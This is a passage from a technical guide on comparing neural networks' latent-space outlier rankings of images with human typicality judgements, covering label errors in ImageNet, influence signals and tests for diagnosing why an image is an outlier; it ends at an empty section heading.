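Suppose people and a network have each ranked six photographs of cats, where 1 is the most typical:

| Photograph | People's rank | Network's rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sitting, facing the camera | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| lying on a sofa | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| behind a wire fence | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| seen from behind | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| half under a blanket | 5 | 5 | 0 |
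| dressed as a lobster | 6 | 3 | −3 |

Spearman's correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. With n images and a rank difference d for each, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 18) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.49

The two rankings give four of the six images the same rank, so the value of 0.49 reflects disagreement about only two images rather than moderate agreement about cats in general. The cat behind the fence looks fairly normal to people but is the network's biggest outlier, possibly because of the wire. People find the cat in the lobster costume the oddest, but it lies near the middle of the network's ranking.

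Now suppose another network ranks the same six photographs 3, 4, 1, 2, 6, 5. The squared differences again add up to 18, so the correlation is the same. But every photograph has moved by one or two places, and none stands out. An analyst who reports only the correlation can't tell these networks apart. (Six images are also far too few for a real test, since random rankings often agree this well.)

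With several hundred images, the analyst can convert both rankings to percentiles and inspect the largest differences in each direction. However, an image that people rank as the oddest can only move towards the middle, so it will often have a large difference just because the two rankings are imperfectly related. The analyst can correct for this by fitting a regression line and inspecting the largest residuals instead. If the correlation is 0.49, the line predicts that an image at people's 100th percentile will be at about the network's 75th. An image that is actually at the 74th is close to the prediction, although its plain difference is −26. An image at people's 50th percentile and the network's 76th has a residual of +26, so it is more worth inspecting.

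Noise in the rankings also limits how high the correlation can go. Suppose the analyst splits the raters into two random halves whose averages correlate at 0.8. The reliability of the full group's averages is then about 2 × 0.8 / (1 + 0.8) = 0.89. If the outlier scores correlate at 0.6 with those from a slightly noisy copy of the images, the highest correlation to expect is roughly √(0.89 × 0.6) = 0.73. A measured correlation of 0.49 is about two-thirds of that. The formula is only a rough guide for ranks, but it helps the analyst avoid mistaking noise in the ratings or the vectors for a fault in the network.

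### How often people find the top-ranked images odd

Sharifi Noorian and colleagues compared a network's ranking with people's judgements on 117,000 photographs in 23 classes, such as "canoe", "lipstick" and "graduation". They trained a small classifier on a pretrained network's features for each photograph and a list of the objects in the photograph, then ranked the images by the activations in the classifier's last hidden layer. They also tried a filter that repeatedly discards the images that simple classifiers predict most easily. The table gives the share of 1,000 selected images that people judged atypical.

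| How the images were selected | Atypical to people (%) |
|---|---|
| Ranking by activations | 22.0 |
| Filter for less predictable images | 25.1 |
| Filter, then ranking | 29.1 |

Even with the best method, people considered seven out of ten selected images ordinary. This may be partly because the raters applied a strict standard, as Sharifi Noorian and colleagues suggest. They give no figure for randomly chosen photographs, so we can't tell how much any of these methods improved on chance. In the main study, people judged an even smaller share of images atypical (1,925 of 10,000, or 19 per cent), although the researchers had selected these images with both the filter and the ranking. Different raters may have used different standards.

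This design also can't show how many images are odd to people but ordinary to the network, because the filter removed the most predictable images before anyone rated them. A cat in a carton could be among the removed images if it was easy for simple classifiers to classify. Filling all four cells of the table requires including a random sample of low-ranked images in the rating task.

The same researchers also compared human judgements with the answers of three classifiers, which they had trained further on 13 of the classes.

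| Network | Correct on typical images (%) | Correct on atypical images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 63.9 | 42.8 |
| VGG19 | 55.7 | 23.0 |
| InceptionV3 | 57.7 | 39.0 |

Three commercial image-recognition services were also less accurate on atypical images. With five guesses allowed, they averaged 18 per cent accuracy on atypical images and 27 per cent on typical ones. All of these systems are now old, so their accuracies are weak evidence about current models. The results do show that errors were related to human judgements of typicality, but the networks also got many typical images wrong.

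The researchers used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an answer, to see what the classifiers relied on. People found a picture of a surfer atypical for "athlete", and DenseNet121 called it a canoe, apparently because of the water. People found a picture of a bird on a beach next to a red boat typical, but the network answered "firefighter", probably because of the colour.

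DenseNet121 also gave some correct answers for doubtful reasons. It recognised ordinary canoes on water partly by the water. A cloud of smoke around a small helicopter was enough for it to correctly label the picture "firefighter", although people found the picture atypical because it showed neither a firefighter nor a fire engine.

These are single examples that the researchers interpreted by eye, and they concern right and wrong answers rather than distances in latent space. Still, the surfer shows why the network's outliers can differ from the ones a person would pick. If water is strong evidence for "canoe", the surfer may lie in a crowded region near the canoes and not look like an outlier when the analyst pools the classes.

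### Asking for reasons

A rating alone doesn't show what the rater found odd. Saleh and colleagues therefore first asked four people to explain in their own words why images looked abnormal. They condensed the answers into 21 reasons, such as "missing part" and "weird object material". Sixty crowd workers then ticked the reasons that applied, with six workers rating each image. Workers could also say that an image looked abnormal for no reason they could name.

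Averaging the ticks gave each image 21 numbers, and clustering the images sorted the reasons into three groups, with fifteen about the object, four about the context and two about the whole scene. The researchers had found many of the images by searching the web for phrases such as "strange street", so the collection doesn't show how common each reason is in ordinary photographs.

Sharifi Noorian and colleagues drew up a list of 20 reasons that also covers the photograph itself, including its lighting, focus, viewpoint and medium. In a random sample of 220 images that people had judged atypical, the most common reasons were:

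- an unusual context (60 per cent)
- an unusual medium, such as a drawing or a doll instead of a photograph of the real thing (36 per cent)
- an unusual shape or other attribute (29 per cent)
- a context that fits another class better (29 per cent)
- an object that is mostly hidden (21 per cent)

The percentages add up to more than 100 because an image can be odd for several reasons. They also depend on how the researchers selected the images, so another collection could give a different order.

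Comparing human judgements with a network's outliers is much more useful when raters give reasons for their judgements. Suppose 40 per cent of the images that raters flagged for an unusual context are among the network's top outliers, but only 5 per cent of those flagged for an unusual material. The layer is then probably much more sensitive to context than to material, and an analyst who cares about material should try another layer. Mikriukov and colleagues saw two kinds of real oddity among their outliers, missing parts and unusual contexts, and both appear in these lists. Broken masks do not, because raters see only the photograph.

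Saleh and colleagues also built a model that scores different kinds of oddity separately, whereas a single distance in latent space mixes them together. Its context score adds up how surprising each object is in this kind of scene and how surprising its location is. Surprise means −log P, where P is the probability in normal images. With a base-2 logarithm, an object that appears in one in eight such scenes has a surprise of 3 bits, and one that appears in one in 1,024 has a surprise of 10 bits. An elephant in a living room would therefore get a high context score even if the elephant itself were normal.

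### Is distance from a prototype the same as typicality?

It is tempting to treat distance from the centre of a category as a ready-made typicality rating. Vidal Pino, Nascimento and Campos (2021), in *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning*, propose a version of this distance that takes into account how much each feature matters to the category:

δ = Σⱼ |ωⱼ| |fⱼ − μⱼ|

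Here fⱼ is the value of feature j in the image, μⱼ is its average over typical images of the category, and ωⱼ is the classifier's weight on it for that category. Suppose "ears" has a weight of 2 for "cat" and "indoor background" has a weight of 0.1. A cat with hidden ears that differs from the average by 1 on "ears" gets a distance of 2, while an outdoor cat that differs by 5 on "indoor background" gets 0.5. Without the weights, the outdoor cat would rank as more unusual, and most people would presumably disagree with that ranking.

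However, the averages must be computed from typical images, and large image collections lack typicality ratings. Vidal Pino and colleagues instead used the images that the classifier assigned to the category with a probability of at least 98 per cent. The score therefore measures distance from images that the classifier labels with high confidence. VGG-16 also labelled images of cats in cartons as cartons with high confidence, so such images would help to define the typical carton.

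For the same reason, Vidal Pino and colleagues had no human ratings to check the resulting typicality scores against, and judged them mainly by looking at how the images were arranged. The natural fix is to collect human ratings for a few hundred images, compute the averages from the images that people find typical, and test how well the distance predicts the ratings of the rest. If it predicts them no better than an unweighted distance, the classifier's weights don't reflect what matters to people.

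### Comparing neighbours instead of ranks

Two networks can rank an image equally high but place it next to very different pictures, so an image's neighbours can reveal mismatches that its rank doesn't show. When Mikriukov and colleagues searched for images similar to a photograph of people playing baseball, the search returned other sports, including skiing, which doesn't take place in a stadium. They see this as a difference between how people understand the scene and how the network represents it, and as a sign that the training data may lack examples.

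They describe this case in words and don't say how often such searches went wrong. It could also have a more mundane explanation. Each search returned five images, so if the collection had only two or three similar baseball scenes, even a perfect search would have had to fill the remaining places with something else. A batter on grass and a skier on snow are also both upright figures against a fairly plain surface, so the vectors that separate them from their backgrounds may be similar. Baseball and skiing formed separate small groups when the same researchers clustered the "person" vectors, so the two sports can't have been mixed up everywhere.

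An odd-one-out task avoids the problem of a small collection. People see three pictures, such as two baseball players and a skier, and choose the one that doesn't belong. To get the network's choice, the analyst finds the two images with the closest vectors and takes the third. A random choice would match a person's choice one time in three. Even 100 images form 161,700 sets of three, so the analyst has to test a sample of them. The sample should include some of the suspicious search results.

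The instructions can also affect people's answers. Someone thinking about the sport will reject the skier, but someone thinking about posture might pair the skier with the batter. If the answers change with the instructions, the network may be using a similarity that the first group of people wasn't thinking about.

Researchers call the agreement between two such sets of similarities representational alignment. Training a network further on people's choices can increase this agreement, but it produces a different network, whose outliers can't replace those of the original. An analyst who wants to check a system already in use has to take the vectors from that system.

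### Concepts that nobody has named

Checking whether a network and people agree on what counts as a cat tests only a concept that someone thought to ask about. Mikriukov and colleagues say that the gap between human and machine perspectives is hard to quantify, and they recommend combining labelled concepts with methods that find features without labels. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this that looks for contradictions between the labelled concepts and the features found without labels.

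One example is a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and uses two concepts, the distance to the North Pole and the distance to the South Pole. On the Earth's surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other, but a diver descending into the ocean can get closer to both at once. The two concepts seem to contradict each other until the traveller adds a third, depth.

In a network, frustration occurs when an unnamed feature relates to two named concepts in a way that doesn't fit their relation to each other:

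sign(Z₁₂) ≠ sign(S₁ⱼ S₂ⱼ)

Z₁₂ is the similarity between the two named concepts, and S₁ⱼ and S₂ⱼ are their similarities to feature j of a sparse autoencoder. If Z₁₂ is 0.5, S₁ⱼ is 0.6 and S₂ⱼ is −0.7, the named concepts are similar to each other, but the feature is similar to the first and opposed to the second. The strength of the contradiction is the absolute value of S₁ⱼ × S₂ⱼ, which is 0.42 here. For each pair of concepts, the method uses the feature with the strongest contradiction.

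These similarities give more weight to directions in latent space that strongly affect the answer. The method estimates these directions from images near the boundary between two answers. Two concept vectors that look unrelated by ordinary measures can therefore turn out to push the answer the same way.

Parisini and colleagues tested this on photographs of gulls and terns, using features from CLIP. One model classified the birds using two concepts, white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and a second model also used a solid wing pattern. In the bird annotations, white upperparts tended to occur with both a gull-like shape and solid wings, but solid wings tended not to occur with a gull-like shape. Adding the wing pattern reduced the contradiction between the first two concepts, as the method predicts. Ordinary Euclidean similarities did not differ between the models.

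The evidence from real images is thin. The p-value was 0.0488, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and it came from ten training runs that shared most of their data. Such overlap usually makes a result look more certain than it is. The researchers had also picked three concepts they knew had a contradictory pattern, so the test shows that the measure can respond to a known missing concept, but not that it can discover an unknown one. The evidence from simulated data is stronger. Across 600 datasets, the weighted measure rose when the hidden concept contradicted the known ones, while the Euclidean version didn't reliably detect it.

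The measure applies to whole concepts, so it doesn't identify which photographs to inspect. An analyst can connect it to an outlier list by taking the feature with the strongest contradiction and looking at the images that activate it most. If these include many of the images that people judged ordinary but the network's scores marked as outliers, the feature may be what people left out of their judgements. The Euclidean result is also a reason for caution about distance-based outlier scores, because two images can be close in Euclidean distance and still differ in a direction that affects the answer.

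### When people are a poor standard

One may object to using human judgement as the standard, because people's ratings depend on the point of view they take, as Medin and Shoben describe, and some images have no single human answer. An average rating of 4 on a seven-point scale can mean that everyone chose 4, or that half of the raters chose 1 and half chose 7, in which case the average matches nobody's opinion. A large residual for such an image isn't evidence about the network, so the analyst should first look at the spread of the ratings and then compare the network with each group of raters separately.

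The objection to using human judgement as the standard is strongest when the task requires distinctions that most people can't make. Someone who knows little about birds may see both a gull and a tern as typical white seabirds. A network that identifies bird species should place them far apart, and training it to match that person's judgements could make it less accurate. The same goes for medical images, where a small mark that a layperson would overlook may decide the diagnosis.

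Expertise also changes how people name things. Most people call a dog a "dog" rather than an "animal" or a "retriever", while dog experts more often name the breed. In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) tested whether two open models that answer questions about images, Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo 7B-D, name things as people do. They asked each model to describe the main subject of 28,250 images in as few words as possible and counted how often the answer contained the everyday name. They then repeated the test, asking each model to answer as an expert.

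| Model | Everyday name, normal prompt (%) | Everyday name, expert prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 60 | 54 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 52 | 49 |

When answering as experts, both models used fewer everyday names, as people do. However, Sawyer and colleagues counted every other answer as a broader or narrower name, and some of these may have been synonyms or wrong answers. The models are also small by current standards. More importantly, a model can choose words like a person without arranging images like one, so this test can't replace a comparison of typicality. Summarizing earlier work, including a 2024 study by Vemuri and colleagues, Sawyer and colleagues report that typicality effects tend to be much stronger in models that combine images and text than in models that use only one.

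Human judgements are still useful despite this objection, but a mismatch with them isn't automatically an error by the network. The task should determine who rates the images. Ordinary users are the right raters for a system that sorts holiday photographs, while birdwatchers are better for one that separates gulls from terns. The analyst should check that the birdwatchers agree with each other before treating their ratings as a standard. If both groups rate the same images, a photograph that the network flags as an outlier and only the birdwatchers find unusual probably shows a real difference that most people miss. If neither group finds it unusual, a bad mask or a spurious feature becomes more likely.

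## How to tell why an image is an outlier

An image can rank high on an outlier list because its mask is faulty, its label is wrong or its category is ambiguous. The photograph may also be damaged or cropped, show a rare but valid kind of object, or have an unusual background. It's also possible that the data is fine but the network never learned to represent such objects well. These causes need different remedies, but the ranking alone doesn't show which one is responsible.

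A good test changes only one of these things. Checking the mask and the label first makes sense because it takes minutes and the later tests depend on both being correct.

### Redraw the mask and rescore

1. Someone who hasn't seen the old mask outlines every instance of the concept in the photograph.
2. The analyst fits a new vector with the same layer and settings.
3. The analyst scores the new vector against the same other images and compares its rank with the old one.

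If the capybara image is an outlier because its mask marks only the animal's contour, filling in the mask should move the vector into the main cloud. A mask also needs to cover every instance of the concept, because any instance left out counts as background. If it covers only one of three similar cars, the fit has to separate that car from the other two, which can produce a very odd vector.

The analyst should expect the image to drop somewhat in rank even if the old mask was fine, because it was picked for its extreme score. If scores from two equally good sets of masks correlate at 0.6, an image that scored 2.5 standard deviations above the average will score about 1.5 above it, on average, with a redrawn mask. To allow for this, the analyst can also redraw the masks of ten top-ranked images whose masks look correct. Only a drop clearly larger than theirs points to a faulty mask.

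### Label the image again without seeing the old label

The crowd workers who checked ImageNet saw the proposed label without alternatives and only had to confirm that such an object was present, as Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) explain in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*. A worker who sees a kayak and the word "canoe" can easily click "yes", and the "canoe" class in ImageNet's validation set contains only kayaks.

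A second labeller should therefore see the outlined object and the full list of categories, including "none of these", but not the old label or the network's answer. Mixing in ordinary images keeps the labeller from assuming that something is wrong with every picture.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) had one person label images blind, including some whose correct label was known. The person rejected none of the correct labels but missed 4 of the 14 wrong ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that a blind labeller's disagreement is stronger evidence that a label is wrong than their agreement is that it is right. If two labellers each missed 29 per cent of the wrong labels independently, both would miss only 8 per cent.

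People's mistakes are often not independent, though. One ImageNet photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, and the two snakes look nearly identical to non-experts. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) identified the snake with a reverse image search that led to a wildlife biologist in Utah. For an image like this, finding out where it was taken is more useful than asking five more people.

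Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 validation images with seven trained annotators. About 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong, and in nearly a third of those cases the image contained no object from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of all images showed objects from several classes, so even a correct label could describe an image poorly. For example, a photograph of a desk may be labelled "computer mouse" even though the mouse is a small part of it.

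Relabelling is itself unreliable. Guo compared this relabelling with an earlier one and found that the two agreed for only 86 per cent of the images on whether the original label was right. Volkov and colleagues also describe an earlier case study of difficult images for which GPT-4o's answers differed from those of their annotators. In about half of these cases, the annotators adopted the model's answer or added it to their own. The model can therefore be used as another labeller, but people should see its answer only after giving their own.

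### When the category is ambiguous

If several blind labellers disagree, the category may have no clear boundary. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook", though most people now treat them as the same thing. Kisel and colleagues found that OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, classified 36 per cent of the training images labelled "laptop" as laptops and 45 per cent as notebooks.

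To find out whether an unclear category is the cause, the analyst can write a definition, give it to new labellers and see whether they agree more often. Volkov and colleagues needed such rules to decide, for example, whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face, and they kept finding new cases while annotating. If a clear definition doesn't help, the photograph probably lacks the information needed to label it. A grey cat whose coat is barely visible might be a "tabby" or a "tiger cat" under any definition.

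An analyst is likely to meet two problems here, broad category definitions and wrong labels, and the "truck" category in MS COCO has both. Mikriukov and colleagues found visually similar vehicles with different labels in clusters of car, bus and truck vectors from DETR, EfficientNet and SWIN. They attributed this to the breadth of "truck", which covers vans, pickups and semi-trailers, and to some regions being masked twice, once as a car and once as a truck.

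A region with two labels can distort measurements of the whole category. Mikriukov and colleagues measure how well two concepts, such as cars and trucks, separate by dividing the smallest distance between any car vector and any truck vector by the largest distance between any two vectors in the combined set. If one region has the same mask under both labels and both fits start from zero, its two vectors are identical and the separation is 0, however far apart the other car and truck vectors are. The researchers report that cars, trucks and buses separated poorly in all six networks, but not how much of this came from double labels.

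A program can find double labels without a network by comparing the masks of different categories within each photograph and listing every pair that overlaps by more than, say, 90 per cent. Removing these pairs and measuring the separation again shows how much of the confusion remains. The rest is more likely to come from the broad definition or from vehicles that really look alike.

### Wrong labels that come in groups

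The WordNet dictionary, from which ImageNet took its classes, defines "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat. The class also contains small wild cats from Central and South America, which many people call tiger cats, as well as actual tigers. OpenCLIP labelled the class's training images as follows:

| OpenCLIP's answer | Share of "tiger cat" images (%) |
|---|---|
| tabby cat | 57.2 |
| tiger | 23.8 |
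| tiger cat | 6.9 |
| another class | 12.1 |

Kisel and colleagues treat the 23.8 per cent as an estimate of how many of these images show tigers. This seems reasonable, since OpenCLIP labelled 99 per cent of the images in the actual "tiger" class as tigers and mistook almost no tabbies for tigers. At that rate, roughly 300 of the class's approximately 1,300 training images would show tigers.

A nearest-neighbour score with a small k would miss a large group of mislabelled images, and cumulative distance doesn't distinguish such a group from a valid sub-concept of the same size. A better check is to compare each group with the other categories. If most of a "tiger cat" cluster lies closer to images labelled "tiger" than to the other tiger cats, someone should look at a few of its images and, if necessary, relabel the whole cluster.

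A network trained on these labels may have learned to label some tigers as tiger cats, and then its outputs won't reveal the error. OpenCLIP did reveal it, probably because it learned from captions instead of ImageNet's labels. The check therefore works best with vectors from a network that wasn't trained on the suspicious labels.

### How well programs find wrong labels

Most automatic methods look for images whose label conflicts with a trained model's prediction. Confident learning, a widely used method from 2021, works this way. The model should not have trained on the image being checked, because a large network can memorise a wrong label and then predict it.

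Guo used 66 networks trained on ImageNet to measure how often such rejections are correct, with the relabelled ImageNet validation set as the standard. In the table, precision is the share of selected images whose label is wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong labels that the method finds. The recall values follow from Guo's other figures.

| Selected images | Share of all images (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
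|---|---|---|---|
| misclassified by one ResNet-50 | about 25 | 28 | about 63 |
| misclassified by all 66 networks | 3.8 | 61 | about 21 |
| lowest average probability for the label | 3.8 | 58 | about 20 |

Choosing images at random would find wrong labels with a precision of 11 per cent. Selecting only the images on which all 66 networks fail raises precision to 61 per cent but misses about four out of five wrong labels. Ranking images by the networks' average probability for the label does almost as well and lets the analyst choose how many images to check.

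The remaining images that all 66 networks got wrong had correct labels. Images with objects from several classes made up 26 per cent of all the shared failures. Only 11 per cent were hard in the usual sense, showing one correctly labelled object that no network recognised. Wrong labels were thus more than five times as common as truly hard images.

The ratio can differ in other collections. Mislabelled images make up 0.8 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test set, but about half of the images left after the strictest selections, such as 7 out of 13. Guo also selected images by the networks' errors rather than by the images' position in latent space, so the precision of an outlier ranking could be quite different. An analyst can measure that precision by relabelling the top 50 images and 50 random ones.

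Guo also tested whether two recent AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, could do the relabelling. An image counted as mislabelled only if both models flagged it. On ImageNet images that other networks had got wrong, the models' precision was 86 per cent and their recall 68 per cent. On random images, precision fell to 68 per cent and recall to 47 per cent. In a sample from ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen to be difficult, they found only one of the 14 or so wrong labels that the human annotator had found. The models are useful for deciding which images to check first, but an image they accept may still have a wrong label.

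### What influence signals catch and miss

An influence signal estimates how much a training example changes the model. The direct way to find out would be to remove the image, train the network again and compare the results, but doing this for every image takes far too long. TracIn, a common approximation, adds up the effects of the training steps that used image i on the error for image j:

I(i → j) = Σₜ (ηₜ / |Bₜ|) ∇L(j, θₜ) · ∇L(i, θₜ)

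Here θₜ are the network's weights at step t, ηₜ is the learning rate and |Bₜ| is the number of images in the batch. ∇L is the gradient of the loss, which shows how the error changes with each weight. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on image i also reduces the error for image j.

Self-influence uses the same image for i and j, so it adds up the squared lengths of the image's own gradients. For the last-layer weights of a two-class network, the gradient's length is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the image's label. Squaring this gives 0.95² = 0.9025 for a label with a probability of 0.05, and 0.05² = 0.0025 for one with a probability of 0.95. If the two images have otherwise similar features, the first has 361 times the self-influence of the second at that step, counting only these weights, so a wrong label stands out when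 the network assigns it a low probability.

In *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2024), Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides compared self-influence with three signals that measure an example's effect on a clean validation set. They added known faults to small samples from three image datasets and three tabular datasets, usually to 10 per cent of the examples, and repeated each test five times.

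Self-influence was the best signal for finding labels that had been changed at random. It did worse when fewer labels were wrong, and much worse when the errors affected only one class. This is a serious limitation for cases like the tigers, where most of the errors go in one direction. A signal that adds up an image's effects on the validation set did worst, because positive and negative effects cancel out. An image that helps with one validation image by 3 and hurts another by 3 gets a total of 0, the same as an image with no effect.

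The researchers could not identify the unusual images with any of the signals. In one test, they added clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST to CIFAR-10 and gave them all the same arbitrary label. In another, they changed the brightness of some images or added stripes. The network learned to assign the clothing pictures to their class with 100 per cent accuracy. This probably explains the failure, since an image has almost no gradient left when the network gives its label a probability near 1.

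Myrtakis and colleagues set the cut-off using the true number of faults, which an analyst wouldn't know, so self-influence may do worse in practice. It is still useful alongside a distance score because of what it misses. If an image ranks high on both, its label is the first thing to check. If it has a high distance score but low self-influence, the network learned its label easily, and the cause is more likely to be a rare object, a damaged image or a wrong label shared by many similar images. This comparison only works for images in the network's training set.

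### Damage, cropping and background

An analyst can test whether a flaw such as blur makes an image an outlier by adding the same flaw to ordinary images. This is usually better than trying to repair the outlier, because sharpening a blurred photograph can't restore detail that the camera never recorded. For a blurred cat, the analyst blurs 20 ordinary photographs of cats to a similar degree, fits new vectors and rescores them. If most of them move to the top of the ranking, the blur is enough to explain the outlier, but if they stay in the middle, something else about the original photograph matters.

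To test whether cropping makes a photograph of a hand an outlier for "person", the analyst can crop 20 ordinary photographs of people so that only a hand remains. If their vectors land near the original photograph's vector, the cropping is the cause.

A much weaker test is to zoom in and see whether the network then gives the expected label. Guo took images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified and tried 324 crops of each. At least one crop produced the original label for 90 per cent of the correctly labelled images, but also for 78 per cent of the wrongly labelled ones. With so many crops, at least one will often resemble the wrong class.

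Testing the background takes two swaps:

1. Cut out the unusual object and paste it onto the backgrounds of five ordinary images of the concept.
2. Remove the object from its own photograph, fill the gap with an image editor, and paste in five ordinary objects of the same concept.
3. Fit and score a vector for each of the ten new images.

Suppose an image of a cow on a beach is at the 98th percentile of outlier scores. Swapping the beach for five fields lowers the average to the 55th percentile, while swapping the cow for five ordinary cows lowers it only to the 93rd. The beach then explains nearly all of the image's rank. If the cow had averaged the 95th percentile in the fields and the ordinary cows had averaged the 50th on the beach, the cow itself would be unusual. If neither swap had produced a high score, the cause would be the combination, such as a white cow on white sand.

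Pasting can leave visible edges and put objects at an implausible size, so the analyst should also move a few ordinary cows between ordinary fields. Any rise in their scores comes from the editing. Removing the surroundings isn't a good substitute for pasting. When Volkov and colleagues cropped ImageNet images to tight boxes around single objects, the accuracy of EVA-02, a strong classifier, fell from 91 to 58 per cent. On larger crops that kept the surroundings but left out other annotated objects, it was 78 per cent. Some of the fall came from small objects that are hard to recognise anyway, but even typical objects may become outliers without their context.

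### Finding the feature that makes an image unusual

The tests so far require a suspicion about the cause. If the analyst has none, a list of the image's unusual features can suggest one. Madeira, Carreiro and colleagues, in *ZEBRA*, describe each image by 152 measurements of its texture, colour and geometry, such as how coarse the texture is. An optional mask restricts the measurements to the object. The program then computes a rarity score for each measurement:

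1. Estimate how common each value is by placing a small bump over every image's value and adding up the bumps. The result is a density curve.
2. Read off the density e at the image's own value and take 1/e, so that rare values get high numbers.
3. Rescale the results for that measurement so that they run from 0 to 100.

Suppose three images have densities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for stripe contrast. The inverses are 2, 2.5 and 10, which become rarity scores of 0, 6 and 100. The program combines the scores for related measurements into one score for texture, one for colour and one for geometry, giving more weight to the rarest measurements.

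The width of the bumps is 2 × IQR / n^(1/3), where IQR is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles and n is the number of images. With 300 images and an IQR of 1, it is about 0.3. A value with no other value within 0.3 of it gets the lowest possible density, whether it lies 0.4 or 40 away from the rest. The score measures how few images have similar values, so the analyst has to look at the value itself to see how extreme it is. For each measurement, the rescaling also gives at least one image a score of 100, even if nothing in the collection is strange.

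Madeira and colleagues tested the ZEBRA score on 290 photographs of horses and 10 of zebras. One zebra scored 96 for texture, 16 for colour and 27 for geometry, so it was an outlier mainly because of its texture, which is a clear and sensible explanation. With a cut-off of 60, the overall score found all ten zebras but also flagged seven horses, for an F1 score of 74 per cent. Isolation Forest, a standard outlier detector, found five zebras and flagged one horse at the same cut-off, for an F1 score of 62.5 per cent. This cut-off favours ZEBRA, because Isolation Forest needed a much lower one to find every zebra. In a second example with cells from cervical screening, the researchers had no experts to check the explanations.

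A rare feature of a photograph may be unrelated to why the network represents the photograph unusually. ZEBRA can partly address this by training a simple classifier to predict, from the 152 measurements, which images another detector flags. It then gives more weight to the measurements the classifier relies on. An analyst could use the top images in a concept-vector ranking as the flagged images. If colour predicts the ranking well and texture doesn't, a rare texture is probably not the reason. PCX avoids this step because it starts from the features that contributed to the network's prediction, but people then have to work out what those features mean.

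### Rescore in other layers and networks

If an image is an outlier in only one layer, the cause may be that layer or a poor fit. If it is an outlier in most layers of one network but ordinary in other networks, that network may have a gap in what it learned. If it is an outlier in several networks, the cause is more likely to be something in the photograph, the label or the mask.

Suppose 5 per cent of the images in a collection have a faulty mask or label, and a network's outlier list includes 60 per cent of the faulty images and 5 per cent of the sound ones. The listed faulty images make up 3 per cent of the collection and the listed sound ones 4.75 per cent, so 39 per cent of the listed images are faulty. Now suppose a second network produces a list with the same rates, and its mistakes are independent of the first network's. Faulty images that appear on both lists make up 1.8 per cent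 of the collection and sound ones only 0.24 per cent, so 88 per cent of the images on both lists are faulty.

But two networks trained on the same photographs may flag the same sound images as outliers. If half of the sound images on the first list are also on the second, the sound images on both lists make up 2.4 per cent of the collection instead of 0.24 per cent. Only 43 per cent of the shared outliers are faulty in that case, hardly more than with one network. Shared training labels or starting weights can have the same effect.

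It is therefore better to compare networks with different training data and methods, such as an ImageNet classifier and a network that learned from captions. Guo's results suggest that agreement between such networks can be informative. Stricter selections contained more wrong labels, and a curve fitted to the ImageNet-trained networks predicted this rise for 22 image–text networks with an average error of 2.4 percentage points.

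Mikriukov and colleagues found that all six of their networks confused cars with trucks and buses, buses with trains, and cats with dogs. They suggest that these confusions may come from biases in the data, though the objects also look alike. Boats were close to elephants only in EfficientNet, SWIN and MobileNetV3, probably because both often appear near water. The training images alone can't explain this confusion, because ViT was trained on ImageNet just as these three networks were, and the researchers do not list the confusion for ViT.

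An image can be an outlier for many networks even when nothing is wrong with it. Volkov and colleagues marked 410 single-label images as renditions, such as toys and drawings, and all ten models they tested were less accurate on these than on single-label images overall, by 1.3 to 9.8 percentage points. The renditions had correct new labels, but most training sets contain far more photographs of real objects than renditions.

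On 284 images of objects that can only be identified by reading text, EfficientNetV2's accuracy was 6.7 points lower than on single-label images overall, while the accuracy of SigLIP2, which learned from images and text, was 7.4 points higher. The images can't be impossible or badly labelled if one network does so well on them, so EfficientNetV2 apparently never learned to use the text.

### A rare object or a gap in the network?

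If the mask, label, image quality and background are all fine, the image probably shows a rare sub-concept, or something the network hasn't learned, or both. More pictures of the same kind help to distinguish these. For an unusual vehicle such as a three-wheeled delivery truck, the analyst can:

1. Find about 20 more photographs of such trucks and draw their masks.
2. Fit a vector to each photograph and check whether the vectors lie close together.
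3. Average ten of the vectors and test how well the average outlines the trucks in the other ten photographs.
4. Repeat the test with 20 ordinary trucks for comparison.

If the three-wheelers' vectors form a compact group and their average works about as well as that of the ordinary trucks, the network can represent three-wheelers, and they were outliers because the collection had too few of them. If their vectors are scattered or mixed with those of motorcycles, and the average works badly, the layer has no consistent representation of them. Another layer or network that passes the same test would confirm that the photographs contain enough information.

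Passing the test doesn't mean that the network gives the right answer for these trucks, or that three-wheelers were rare in the training data. They may be rare only in the analyst's collection, in which case adding more three-wheelers to it will change the ranking but not the network.

### Causes, tests and likely remedies

| Cause | Sign | Test | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty mask | the outline misses part of the object or another instance | redraw the mask and rescore | correct the mask |
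| Wrong label | blind labellers agree on another category | relabel blind and consult experts or the image's source | correct the label, and check similar images |
| Ambiguous category | blind labellers disagree, or two categories share a region | write a definition and have new people label | clarify, split or merge categories |
| Damaged or cropped image | blur, noise or missing parts | apply the same damage or crop to ordinary images | replace the image, or add similar ones if users will send them |
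| Unusual background | the object looks ordinary but its surroundings don't | swap backgrounds with ordinary images | add varied backgrounds |
| Rare but valid sub-concept | correct label, few similar images | collect similar images and see whether they form a compact group | keep the image and collect more |
| Gap in what the network learned | ordinary in other networks, or similar images scatter | rescore in differently trained networks and test an average vector | train on more such images or change the network |

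## How to test whether outliers predict the model's errors

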